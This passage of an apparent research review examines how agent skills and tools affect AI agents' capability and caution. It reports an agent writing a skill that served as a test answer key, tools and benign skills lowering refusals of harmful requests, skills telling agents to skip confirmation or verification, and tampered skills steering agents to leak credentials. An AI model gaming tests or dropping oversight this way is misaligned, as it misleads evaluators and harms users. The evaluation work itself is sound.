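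The procedure had two stages. One session received the task and Anthropic's skill for writing skills, with an instruction to write reusable guidance and not solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with only the resulting files. Li and colleagues examined a dozen runs with extreme results to see what went wrong. In Codex and Gemini CLI, most of the agents they examined never opened the new skills. In Claude Code, where both stages shared one run, writing sometimes used up effort that should have gone to the task. Other skills contained confident mistakes, such as a script that converted units that needed no conversion and made an object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The researchers later changed that task's test to accept the agent's interpretation as well, so it is a weaker example than it first appears.)

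The result shows that this way of writing skills failed, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the skills' text. A skill that an agent never opens shouldn't lower its score by 11 points, so some of the loss remains unexplained. The clearest success was also misleading. The task was to fix a web page that shifts as it loads, and the agent wrote a skill that named the faulty components and listed every element the test would check. In the next session, the agent passed by following this skill, which was in effect an answer key.

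Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, got much better results by having an agent test and revise its drafts. The method starts with a nearly empty skill and proceeds as follows:

1. An agent attempts training tasks with the current skill, and the system records every action.
2. A second agent, the optimiser, reads the record and works out why attempts failed.
3. It writes one or two new versions of the skill. For each, it states what should improve and which result would prove the idea wrong.
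4. The system scores each version on validation tasks.
5. A separate reviewer, which doesn't see the optimiser's reasoning, rejects versions that change nothing important or that the agent never opens.
6. The optimiser picks a version to continue from or stops. It can write at most four versions in total.

The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, so the optimiser can revise them by the same steps. It scores each revision by how much the resulting task skills improve. In one case, its rules had led it to accept a new version that only tied with the old one and still had the original fault, so it added a requirement to check for progress on that fault first. The model's weights stay fixed, and the optimiser can't change how the system calculates scores.

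The researchers tested the finished skills on 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in Codex and five runs per task:

| Skills available | All 83 tasks | The 7 cybersecurity tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 51.4% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% | 68.6% |
| Written by the agent without testing | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| SkillEvolver, an earlier optimiser | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9% | 54.3% |
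| Skill∞ with revised instructions | 60.7% | 51.4% |

Most of the improvement came from testing and revising the task skills, which raised the score by 10.4 points over no skills. Letting the optimiser revise its own instructions added another 4.8 points. Skill∞ also beat human-curated skills overall when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the harness. With Skill∞, the agent passed 30.5% of runs on the 19 tasks that it had never solved alone or with human-curated skills. So people who test an agent only with human-written skills may underestimate what it could do.

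The comparison with human authors is slightly uneven because the optimiser is instructed to read the training tasks' test code and, where useful, their reference solutions, whereas SkillsBench contributors had to write their skills independently of the benchmark. How far the 60.7% reflects generally useful skills depends on how closely the training tasks resemble the test tasks. Skill∞ also needs a reliable automatic score, which many kinds of work don't have. Where one exists, the method takes fairly little compute. Optimising a skill used about 8.7 million input tokens on average, most of them cached.

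Cybersecurity was an exception to the overall gain. Skill∞ succeeded in 51.4% of runs there, the same rate as without skills, compared with 68.6% for human-curated skills. Each rate comes from 35 runs, five on each of seven tasks, so the gap is only six successes. Human-curated skills also led with GPT-5.6 Luna, 74.3% to 62.9%, but in the OpenCode harness Skill∞ led by one success. There is too little data to conclude that agents are bad at writing security skills, but there is also no evidence that this method improves performance in cybersecurity.

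### Skills compiled from a stronger model's work

Another way to get skills is to record a strong model as it works and turn its successes into instructions for weaker ones. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial service that does this, sold by their employer, Zep AI. The strong model, or teacher, was Claude Opus 5.5. The service wrote skills only from runs that an outside check had confirmed as successful, and it removed details such as names and account numbers. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills.

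The researchers used three main benchmarks. In one, agents serve simulated bank customers. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate nine simulated apps, and in EnterpriseOps-Gym, they do office work, such as managing calendars and support tickets, under written policies. Skills raised the success rate by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points in all 26 combinations of benchmark, model and reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before acting). On EnterpriseOps-Gym, each of the three models did better with skills at the lowest effort than without them at the highest.

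In some cases the cheaper model also outscored its teacher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 56.8–58.3% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, compared with 52.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 98.0% at its highest effort, compared with the teacher's 97.3%. These results don't show that skills made the cheaper models more capable than the teacher, because the cheaper models were repeating tasks the teacher had already done and had notes from its successful attempts, while the teacher had started without notes. The teacher also attempted each task in these two benchmarks only once, so its score is less certain. The AppWorld gap is about one task in 147, and DeepSeek was already close on EnterpriseOps-Gym, at 48–50% without skills. A fair comparison would also give the teacher the skills and let it try again.

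The gains came mostly from tasks the teacher had solved. On the banking benchmark, the cheaper models improved by 17.0 points on tasks the teacher had passed in all four attempts, but by only 0.6 points on tasks it had never passed. Chalef and colleagues argue that this pattern suggests the content of the skills produced the gains, since the longer prompt and extra tool that came with the skills were the same for every task.

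Evidence that the skills help with new tasks is weaker. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, scores on tasks that the teacher had failed still rose by 2.0 to 5.6 points, perhaps because of skills for related tasks. A clearer test used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own successes and then played in new rooms. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4% when every prompt included the same worked example, which often showed the wrong kind of chore. When the example matched the chore, the rate rose from 74.6% to 82.8%. The same skills therefore added either 32.6 or 8.2 points, depending on how good the original prompt was. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a system's best performance, affects scores both with and without a module, and a poor baseline can make the module look more powerful than it is.

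### Libraries that keep changing

Some agents keep adding to a library of self-written skills as they work. *Dynamic Agent Skills* covers 124 papers, most on such systems, and describes a loop in which experience changes the library and the library changes what the agent does next. An uplift measured in March may therefore be out of date by June, even if the model has not changed. The survey also notes that benchmarks often report only the final performance, not how the library changed along the way.

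An agent's mistakes can persist when it writes rules from its own records. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a faulty rule can lead to faulty actions, which the agent records and then uses to write a new rule with the same fault. Deleting the first rule doesn't remove the record. They tested several ways of storing experience over ten rounds and scored the agents on tasks kept out of training. A method that helps one model learn can badly harm another. ExpeL, an existing method, stores general lessons that the agent has written. Compared with a basic agent that stored nothing, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate on ALFWorld from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%. Each agent wrote its own lessons, so the two libraries differed.

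Wang and colleagues propose storing only the records of past attempts. Their agent can write fresh guidance from those records for each task, and it discards the guidance afterwards. They compared it with an agent that stored its lessons, using three models on three benchmarks. Their agent had the higher success rate in all nine combinations, by 4.6 to 18.6 points. The method doesn't fully prevent errors from carrying over, because a record of faulty actions can still lead to faulty guidance later.

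Chalef and colleagues found a simpler way for a learned skill to go wrong. Two AppWorld tasks were nearly identical, except that one covered songs a user had "liked and downloaded" and the other covered songs the user had "liked or downloaded". The service merged them into one skill and kept only one of the rules. In two of the nine AppWorld comparisons, agents then did worse on that group of tasks than without skills.

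### Uplift in cybersecurity

These studies come closest to measuring dangerous capabilities in their cybersecurity tasks, but the evidence is limited. On SkillsBench, curated skills raised the average success rate on cybersecurity tasks from 29.5% to 48.4%. But there are only seven of these tasks, mostly about defence, such as fixing known flaws and detecting intrusions. Two tasks account for the whole gain. Success rose from zero to 81.5% on an intrusion-detection task and from 1.9% to 61.1% on a task about auditing software dependencies. Average success on the other five fell by 1.7 percentage points.

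*When Skills Don't Help* examines attack skills by reanalysing 180 runs of an agent in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. The agent had one of four amounts of documentation, from 591 to 36,001 tokens, which the paper treats as equivalent to having no skills, skills from experience, curated skills or comprehensive skills. It concludes that the benefit of skills "collapses" in this setting. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), the four success rates differed by at most 8.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

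That isn't strong evidence that skills have no effect. If the runs were divided evenly, each condition had 45. At success rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 21 percentage points, so an uplift as large as the SkillsBench average could go undetected.

The proposed explanation is that the agent's tools returned precise error messages, so the agent could correct itself without written guidance. This is plausible for contests in which an attack visibly succeeds or fails. Error messages wouldn't help with the flood-risk task, because a program that uses the wrong statistical distribution can run without any error. The survey overstates the result by treating it as proof that the value of skills is inversely proportional to feedback, since one nonsignificant comparison can't establish such a relationship.

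An older result suggests larger gains. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o answered 87.8% of multiple-choice questions about capture-the-flag techniques but solved only 19.5% of the actual challenges. An agent that could look up relevant knowledge and had a better interactive environment solved 36.5%. The researchers made both changes together, so the 17-point gain can't be credited to a single module, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. Still, a skill might narrow the gap between knowing a technique and carrying it out.

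None of these studies measures how much skills add to an agent's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons. The cybersecurity results are too few and too mixed to support a general figure, and the SkillsBench average of 17 points of uplift would be a poor basis for a safety margin. A developer who needs a margin for a particular danger would have to run the paired test on tasks from that area, with the best modules an attacker could realistically obtain or write.

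## How modules change an agent's caution and refusals

An agent may fail to do something harmful because it can't (capability) or because it won't (propensity). For a harmful request, the two combine as

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Suppose an agent attempts 10% of harmful requests and succeeds in half of those attempts, so it completes 5% of the requests. Someone then installs a skill whose only instruction is to carry out requests without questioning them. The skill adds no ability, so the agent still succeeds in half of its attempts, but if it now attempts 40% of harmful requests, it completes 20%. A capability test in which testers persuade the agent to try every task would give the same score before and after the skill is installed. A test that counts only completed tasks would show 15 percentage points of uplift, all of it from fewer refusals.

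### Refusals fall when tools are present

Loading a tool adds its definition to the context, and this may be enough to make a model refuse less. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a public benchmark of harmful requests that an agent would carry out with tools. They kept each request the same and changed what surrounded it:

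1. **Conversation.** The model has no tools and an instruction to answer in prose.
2. **Agent framing.** The system prompt describes the model as an autonomous assistant with real tools, but the context contains no tool definitions.
3. **Tools visible.** The context also contains the tools that the harmful request needs and seven general ones, such as a tool for sending email. The model still has an instruction to answer in prose.
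4. **Tool use.** The instruction is now to carry out the request by calling the tools.

These are the shares of harmful requests that each model refused:

| Model | Conversation | Agent framing | Tools visible | Tool use | Change from conversation to tool use, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 74.4% | 53.7% | −43.4 (−53.8 to −32.9) |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 73.0% | 29.5% | −67.3 (−77.0 to −56.9) |
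| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 39.5% | 9.6% | −84.4 (−90.8 to −77.5) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 64.2% | 60.7% | −28.4 (−37.1 to −20.6) |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 53.5% | 45.4% | −27.1 (−35.5 to −18.8) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 85.0% | 78.0% | −15.5 (−23.3 to −8.4) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 67.3% | −27.3 (−36.6 to −18.8) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 82.6% | 79.4% | −20.4 (−28.5 to −12.6) |

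Agent framing alone had little effect on refusal rates. For five of the eight models, the 95% interval for the change includes zero. Refusal rates rose by about 8 points for two of the others and fell by 1.7 points for gpt-oss-20b. Once the tools were visible, every model refused less often. Refusal rates also fell by 6 to 39 points in a variant whose system prompt did not encourage tool calls, and none of the intervals for those changes includes zero.

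However, the scoring method changed at the same step. A language model judged whether each answer was a refusal in the first two conditions, and a program checked for calls to the harmful function in the other two. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could explain part of the gap. The change in scoring can't explain the further drop between the last two conditions, which ranged from 3 points for gpt-oss-20b to 44 for Qwen3-32B. The study also had no condition with only irrelevant tools, so it doesn't show that loading those alone makes a model less cautious.

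Conversational tests poorly predicted how often the models would refuse requests when they had tools. The two Qwen models refused 97% of requests in conversation, but with tools the larger one refused 30% and the smaller one 54%. The models still had information about which requests were harmful, because the researchers could use their internal activations to separate harmful from harmless requests fairly well when tools were present. But when the activations indicated the same level of harmfulness, the models refused less often with tools than in conversation.

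*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a different method. The researchers wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and used 20 fixed rules to detect forbidden tool calls, such as a request for protected health data. Five open-weight models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. When the researchers reworded the refused requests for a setting with tools, the models made forbidden calls on 10% to 52% of them.

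Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found the same pattern in six models, including Claude and GPT-5.2. Depending on the model, 21–80% of all interactions contained no forbidden call, but among interactions with at least one tool call, the range was only 11–24%. Claude did well mainly because it made no tool calls in 74% of interactions, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. If an agent rarely causes harm because it rarely uses tools, a module that gets it to use them may make it cause harm more often.

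Both studies also show that a few lines of text can change how cautious a model is. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, safety reminders in the system prompt cut Gemma 3 27B's rate of forbidden calls on refused requests from 25% to 3%, and Qwen3-14B's from 63% to 39%. Encouragement to use tools raised Mistral 7B's rate from 25% to 49% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 37% to 25%, so testers can't assume the direction of such an effect. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, safety reminders raised the share of GPT-5.2's interactions without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%.

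Training a model to refuse in prose doesn't reliably prevent harmful tool calls without disrupting harmless ones. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a small pilot in which such training reduced harmful tool calls in three cases and preserved nearly all harmless ones. After the same training, two other models stopped calling tools even for harmless requests, and a third produced repeated fragments of tool calls.

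### Ordinary skills can make an agent less cautious

A skill usually adds a procedure as well as access to tools. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested five models with and without skills that contained no harmful instructions, using three benchmarks with matched harmless and harmful requests. The skills raised the success rate on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 points. They also raised the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent carried out at least one prohibited action, by an average of 10.3 points, with increases in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

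In one example, an agent was asked to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, it identified the hazard and refused, but with general guidance on household tasks, it noted the risk and turned the microwave on anyway.

Only skills that matched the request made the agents noticeably less safe, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the result. Averaging the published rates gives an unsafe action rate of 43.1% without skills, 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 53.4% with matching skills. For Qwen3-30B, the researchers also removed the step-by-step procedures and kept the descriptions, which lowered the unsafe action rate by 8 to 19 points, depending on the benchmark.

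The unsafe action rate mixes propensity with capability, because an agent that gets its first command wrong does no harm and counts as safe. The paired runs help a little in separating the two. Of 151 harmful requests that Qwen3-30B had handled safely without skills, 50 led to a prohibited action with them, and in 24 of those 50 the agent never finished the harmful task. The change went the other way on only 11 of 165 requests. In those 24 cases the agent became less cautious without becoming able to complete the task, so propensity probably accounts for a good part of the increase. Zhang and colleagues used fairly small models, and the size of the effect could be quite different in the strongest current ones.

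Revising skills to improve task success can make agents act unsafely more often. The researchers ran 100 rounds of revision, using success on harmless tasks to decide which changes to keep. Average success rose by 9.6 points over the starting skills, but the unsafe action rate also rose by 4.9 points. An optimiser of the kind described in the last section would also fail to detect such an increase if its score covered only completed tasks.

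### Instructions that loosen or tighten oversight

Some skills address caution directly, with instructions about when the agent should ask, report or stop. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, counted such instructions in 1.53 million distinct English skills from public GitHub repositories. They split each skill into units (a sentence, bullet point, table cell or line of code) and searched for 36 patterns, such as "without asking". This gave 1.37 million candidate units, which they classified with four questions:

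1. Does the unit tell the agent how human oversight applies to its actions? If so, it is a directive. A table that merely documents a `--yes` option is not.
2. Does the directive leave people with less control (loosening) or more (tightening)? "Push without confirmation" loosens oversight in a list of steps and tightens it under the heading "Never".
3. What does it act on, such as confirmation or reporting?
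4. If it loosens oversight, does it apply only under some condition, such as during automated tests?

Sanko labelled or reviewed 2,097 units by hand, and a language model independently labelled 1,000 of them. Agreement on the main labels was high in the final round (Cohen's κ of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). A trained classifier then labelled the rest.

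Tightening is much more common than loosening. In the hand-labelled sample, 36.4% of candidate units tightened oversight (95% interval 33.7–39.2%) and 13.3% loosened it (11.7–15.0%). By the classifier's labels, about one skill in six contains a tightening directive and one in seventeen, or about 88,000 skills, contains a loosening one. The two kinds also tend to act on different things:

| What the directive acts on | Example that loosens oversight | Share of loosening | Share of tightening |
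|---|---|---|---|
| Permission flags | Run the installer with `--yes` | 33.9% | 2.4% |
| Confirmation | Go ahead without asking the user | 27.4% | 46.3% |
| Stopping | Keep working until everything is done | 16.0% | 1.0% |
| Safeguards | Commit with `--no-verify` | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| Automatic actions | Commit finished work automatically | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Reporting | Don't announce each commit | 4.5% | 11.3% |
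| Consequential actions | Push whenever you like | 3.0% | 20.2% |

Most loosening directives are for convenience. For example, people install software with `--yes` to avoid answering a routine question. Sanko and Tian found no sign that most of the people who wrote these skills meant harm, and their definition of loosening is broad enough to include an instruction to continue testing after the first failure. A smaller, more worrying group of about 12,500 skills, or 0.8%, combines a loosening directive with destructive commands, administrator rights or a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it.

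The main concern is that most loosening directives, an estimated 70.1% (63.9–75.8%), apply unconditionally. An author may write "don't ask for confirmation" with a disposable test machine in mind, but the line still applies when someone else's agent loads the skill on a company server. Among skills with the same amount of oversight language, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights had 1.7–1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening directive. They were no more likely to contain tightening directives. Skills that write to version control were an exception, with twice the odds of containing one.

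Copying spreads loosening directives but doesn't make them more common overall. They appear in 5.8% of distinct skills and in 5.4% of all skills when every copy is counted. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with loosening directives account for half of all the copies that contain one. People who adapt a skill rarely change its oversight directives; in the main analysis, 93.4% of edited versions left them as they were. Changing a small number of popular skills could therefore make a large difference, although existing copies would need updating too.

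Skill scanners, programs that look for dangerous content in skills, mostly miss these directives. The researchers tested two open-source scanners on 400 hand-labelled units, of which 61 loosened oversight:

| Method | Share of loosening directives found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's scanner, fixed rules only | 2% | 14% |
| Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 | 15% | 39% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector, fixed rules only | 21% | 21% |
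| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 46% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 with the researchers' coding scheme | 61% | 71% |

When SkillSpector used GPT-5.4, nearly a quarter of its flags were on directives that tighten oversight, such as a rule against automatic approval. GPT-5.4 did much better with the researchers' own questions, which suggests that the scanners fail mainly because their developers designed them to find malicious content. Even the best method missed about two in five of the directives it should have flagged.

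The count of one in seventeen could be too high or too low. The classifier makes errors, but the search patterns probably caused a larger error by missing directives. In a separate check, the patterns caught an estimated 32% of loosening directives (14–75%) and 16% of tightening ones (10–25%). The true numbers are therefore probably higher, and tightening directives may outnumber loosening ones by more than the counts show.

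Sanko and Tian measured text and didn't run any agents. The system-prompt experiments make it plausible that such lines affect behaviour, but the SKILL-USE tests showed that agents often ignore parts of a skill. This also makes directives that call for more caution less reliable, and "ask before deploying" in one skill doesn't necessarily cancel "deploy without asking" in another.

### Checkpoints in the harness and checkpoints in text

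Whether a directive that loosens an agent's caution removes a safeguard depends on how the safeguard is implemented. Sanko and Tian distinguish checkpoints that the harness enforces from those that exist only as instructions. Suppose a company wants a manager to approve every payroll file before it is sent outside the company. It could add that rule to the office assistant's system prompt, or it could set the harness to hold each outgoing transfer until a manager clicks a button. If a skill contains "send files without asking", the model may follow the skill instead of the system prompt, but the harness will still hold the transfer until a manager approves it.

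In Claude Code, for example, the harness, not the model, enforces permission rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. An "allow" rule lets a tool run without approval, an "ask" rule requires a person's approval, and a "deny" rule blocks the tool. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. Deny rules hold in every mode, including one that bypasses permission prompts.

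A module can still weaken some of these checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | What enforces it | How a module can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask before deploying" in a prompt or skill | Nothing outside the model | A contrary instruction in another module |
| A test that runs before each code commit | The version-control program | An instruction to use the option that skips the test |
| An approval prompt for a tool | The harness | A field in the skill that approves the tool in advance |
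| A deny rule for a command | The harness | A script that does the same thing through another command |
| A sandbox that limits files and network access | The operating system | Text alone cannot; someone has to change the settings |

The advance approval comes from the `allowed-tools` field mentioned in the first section. An older version of Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a skill that lists three read-only tools, which then run without a permission request while the skill is active. That is fairly harmless, but skill authors can write much broader approvals. A lesson from Claude with Skills, an online course, includes a pattern that approves every command of the version-control program git, which would include publishing code as well as reading it. The lesson justifies this by saying that the user consented by invoking the skill. That argument is much weaker when the model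 loads the skill by itself, which Claude Code permits unless the skill's settings prevent it.

Sandboxes are harder to bypass through persuasion. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe them as limits that hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. But someone has to set them up, and the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code comes with no file restrictions configured, so any command the user approves can reach sensitive files on the computer.

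Zhang and colleagues tested a separate checker, outside the agent's own instructions, that reviewed each proposed tool call and ended the run if it judged the call unsafe. With skills loaded, the checker cut Qwen3-30B's unsafe action rate on AgentHarm from 30.7% to 6.9%, which was also the rate with the checker and no skills. The rate fell from 66.2% to 20.0% on a benchmark of computer tasks and from 86.7% to 44.0% on household tasks. The checker also stopped some legitimate work, which reduced success on harmless tasks by 3 to 8 points. This kind of checker can misjudge a call, whereas a deny rule blocks every command that matches it.

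### How the harness affects resistance to harmful skills

The skills discussed so far were written with good intentions. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, tested what happens when someone has tampered with a skill or the files around it. They built 155 cases from 47 SkillsBench tasks. In each case, the user's request is harmless, but the skill's instructions, scripts or supporting files steer the agent towards something unsafe. In one, an agent building a web page included stored login details in the finished file. Each case has its own program that checks both the agent's output and its records for evidence of the unsafe behaviour.

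The results depended on the pairing of model and harness:

| Harness | Model | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
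| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |

GLM-5.1 behaved unsafely in 78 cases in Codex and 52 in Claude Code, although it completed about as many tasks in each. For MiniMax-M2.7, the harness made almost no difference. Jin and colleagues ran only these two models in more than one harness, so Claude Opus 4.6's low rate of unsafe behavior could come from the model, from Claude Code or from the way they work together. Models also differ when the request itself is harmful. In *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out a whole harmful sequence, Opus 4.7 only its first step and Sonnet 4.6 none of it.

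Agents were most vulnerable to misleading context, such as false examples or reference material, which led to unsafe behaviour in 58.7% of cases on average. Tampering with the programs that run the agent's code succeeded in 19.2% of cases. That figure is low partly because the model provider's safety filter, rather than the agent itself, stopped some of the GPT-5.5 runs before they finished, and the benchmark counted those runs as safe.

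Completing a task doesn't show that an agent behaved safely. In one set of 60 cases with GPT-5.4 in Codex, the agent fully completed 19 tasks but behaved unsafely in 8 of those. A user who looked only at the finished work could easily have missed the unsafe behavior.

Jin and colleagues tested two defences on the same 60 cases, one made of text and one enforced by the harness. The text defence gave GPT-5.4 in Codex a trusted safety skill and a file of security rules. Unsafe behaviour fell from 25 cases to 18, and completed tasks fell from 20 to 15. Some of the drop in unsafe behaviour may be chance, because three runs without a defence produced 25, 25 and 29 unsafe cases. The enforced defence, tested on GLM-5.1 in Claude Code, combined deny rules with automatic scans for secrets and injected instructions. Unsafe behaviour went from 19 cases to 20. The rules blocked eight tool calls in six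 cases, mostly obviously destructive commands, but the agent still behaved unsafely in four of those six. An enforced rule stops only the actions its author anticipated, and most of these attacks worked through ordinary actions, such as writing a file.

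## Why individually safe modules can be unsafe together

Modules can be dangerous in combination even if nobody has tampered with them. A reviewer who checked the office assistant's file reader and sender separately could reasonably approve both, and the assistant could then read the payroll file and send it to anyone.

### A model of capabilities and rules

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes an agent by its capabilities and by rules for combining them. A rule (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in the set S also gains every capability in the set T. If even one input is missing, the rule does nothing. The office assistant needs only one rule:

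{read payroll, send data outside} → {leak payroll}

The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach from A. The computation starts with A, adds the results of every rule whose inputs are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. In Spera's example of a travel agent, the starting set has two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. The closure, reached after five rounds, has 12 capabilities. The last to appear is a discounted package, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance together.

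Defining safety also requires a list of forbidden capabilities, such as leaking the payroll. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities. This definition depends on what an agent could do, so an agent that can leak the payroll counts as unsafe even if it would always refuse to.

### The three-node proof

The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Under this rule, an agent that starts with only u₁ or only u₂ can't gain f, but an agent that has both can.

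1. cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂. This set is safe.
2. cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, because the rule also needs u₁. This set is safe too.
3. cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, because both inputs are present. The union is unsafe.

Suppose an office assistant has one skill that reads the payroll and another that sends data outside the company. Together, the two skills let it leak the payroll. Reviewing each skill more carefully wouldn't prevent this, because neither has a fault to find.

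The proof needs a rule with at least two inputs. If every rule had only one, each capability in the closure would trace back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. Then cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and two safe sets would always be safe together.

Spera calls this the first formal proof for systems built from capabilities, but the general effect was known much earlier. *When Safe Skills Collide* notes that McCullough showed in 1988 that connecting two secure systems can destroy a security property that each has, and that software engineers have long written contracts between components to deal with such problems. The mathematics is simple, and the theorem doesn't show how often real modules combine this way. Spera examined 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that required several capabilities together. This suggests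 that rules with several inputs are common, but it doesn't show that many of them lead to harm.

The model also cannot represent a module that makes an agent safer. Adding a capability can only enlarge the closure, so it can never make an unsafe set safe. In the model, every subset of a safe set is therefore safe, but this is sometimes false for real modules. If the office assistant has a skill that removes bank details before it shares a file, taking that skill away could make the assistant more dangerous.

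### Checking a new rule

An update to a module can add a new rule without adding a new module. Suppose the assistant has the file reader and a calendar tool but no sender. The calendar's developer then lets users attach files to invitations for people outside the company, which adds the rule {create invitations} → {send data outside}. Spera's check for a new rule has two steps:

1. See whether the current closure contains all the rule's inputs. If one is missing, the rule can't fire and the agent is as safe as it was.
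2. Otherwise, add the rule's outputs and compute the closure again. The agent is still safe if no forbidden capability appears.

The assistant can create invitations, so under the new rule it can also send data outside. That was the last input the payroll rule needed, so the check reports a possible leak. A reviewer who looked only at the new rule's direct output would miss this, because sending data isn't forbidden by itself. A rule that can't fire yet also has to stay on the list, because the agent may load the missing module later.

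The check is fast, taking time proportional to n + mk at worst for n capabilities and m rules with at most k inputs each. Spera (2026) shows in *Capability Safety as Datalog* that the model is equivalent to a simple language of if-then rules from database research, so methods for updating databases can revise only the results that a change affects.

The check's main weakness is that it depends on a complete list of rules. If nobody has noticed that calendar invitations can carry files, the closure will contain no leak and the check will wrongly pass the assistant. A complete list is especially hard to write for language models, which can use tools in ways their developers didn't plan. For example, a tool meant only for looking up web pages can also send data out if the agent writes the data into the address it requests.

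Spera suggests learning the rules from records of past runs. The paper's abstract gives a bound on how many runs this takes, but its section on future research treats the question as open. The bound grows in proportion to n^(2k), where n is the number of capabilities and k is the maximum number of inputs per rule. With 20 capabilities and up to three inputs per rule, n^(2k) is 64 million. Past runs also contain no evidence about combinations that no agent has used yet, and new modules create such combinations.

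### An error about diminishing returns

Spera also states a theorem that the size of the closure is submodular, meaning that adding a capability to a set never enlarges the closure by more than adding it to a subset of that set would. The three-node example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to the empty set enlarges the closure by one capability, from 0 to 1, but adding it to {u₁} enlarges the closure by two, from 1 to 3.

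The proof wrongly treats the size of the closure as a rank function, a measure from combinatorics that has diminishing returns (submodularity). The three-node theorem doesn't depend on this step and still holds. But the paper also uses submodularity to guarantee that adding the most useful capability at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible result, and that guarantee no longer follows. The second version of the paper still contains the error. *Capability Safety as Datalog* names two limitations of the original framework that it aims to fix, but this error isn't one of them.

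The corrected result is more worrying for testers than the original. Diminishing returns would have let them treat a module's effect alone as an upper limit on its effect in any larger set. With rising returns, a module that adds almost nothing alone can add a great deal to an agent that already has a complementary module. This fits the "superadditive risk" that *Unsafe Only in Combination* describes when an agent combines untrusted text, private data and an outbound tool.

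### How many pairs of real skills are risky

*When Safe Skills Collide* estimates how common risky pairs of skills are, using a framework called SkillReact. The researchers collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry. A program searched each skill's text and code for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and starting other programs. The researchers defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities and counted a skill as individually safe if it didn't complete any of them on its own.

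Only 651 skills passed. The other 57% completed a forbidden combination on their own, so a company that enforced this policy strictly would have to reject most of the registry before considering pairs. The 651 skills that passed form 211,575 pairs, of which 47,075 (22.25%) completed a forbidden combination together.

The search program flags far too many pairs of skills. For example, it can treat the phrase "no API keys needed" as a sign that a skill handles credentials. The researchers therefore audited 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models labelled every flag, and a person who could see their labels made the final decision. A flag counted as real if both skills had the capabilities in question and the harm was plausible. After weighting by how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of flags were real (95% interval 11.3–27.4%).

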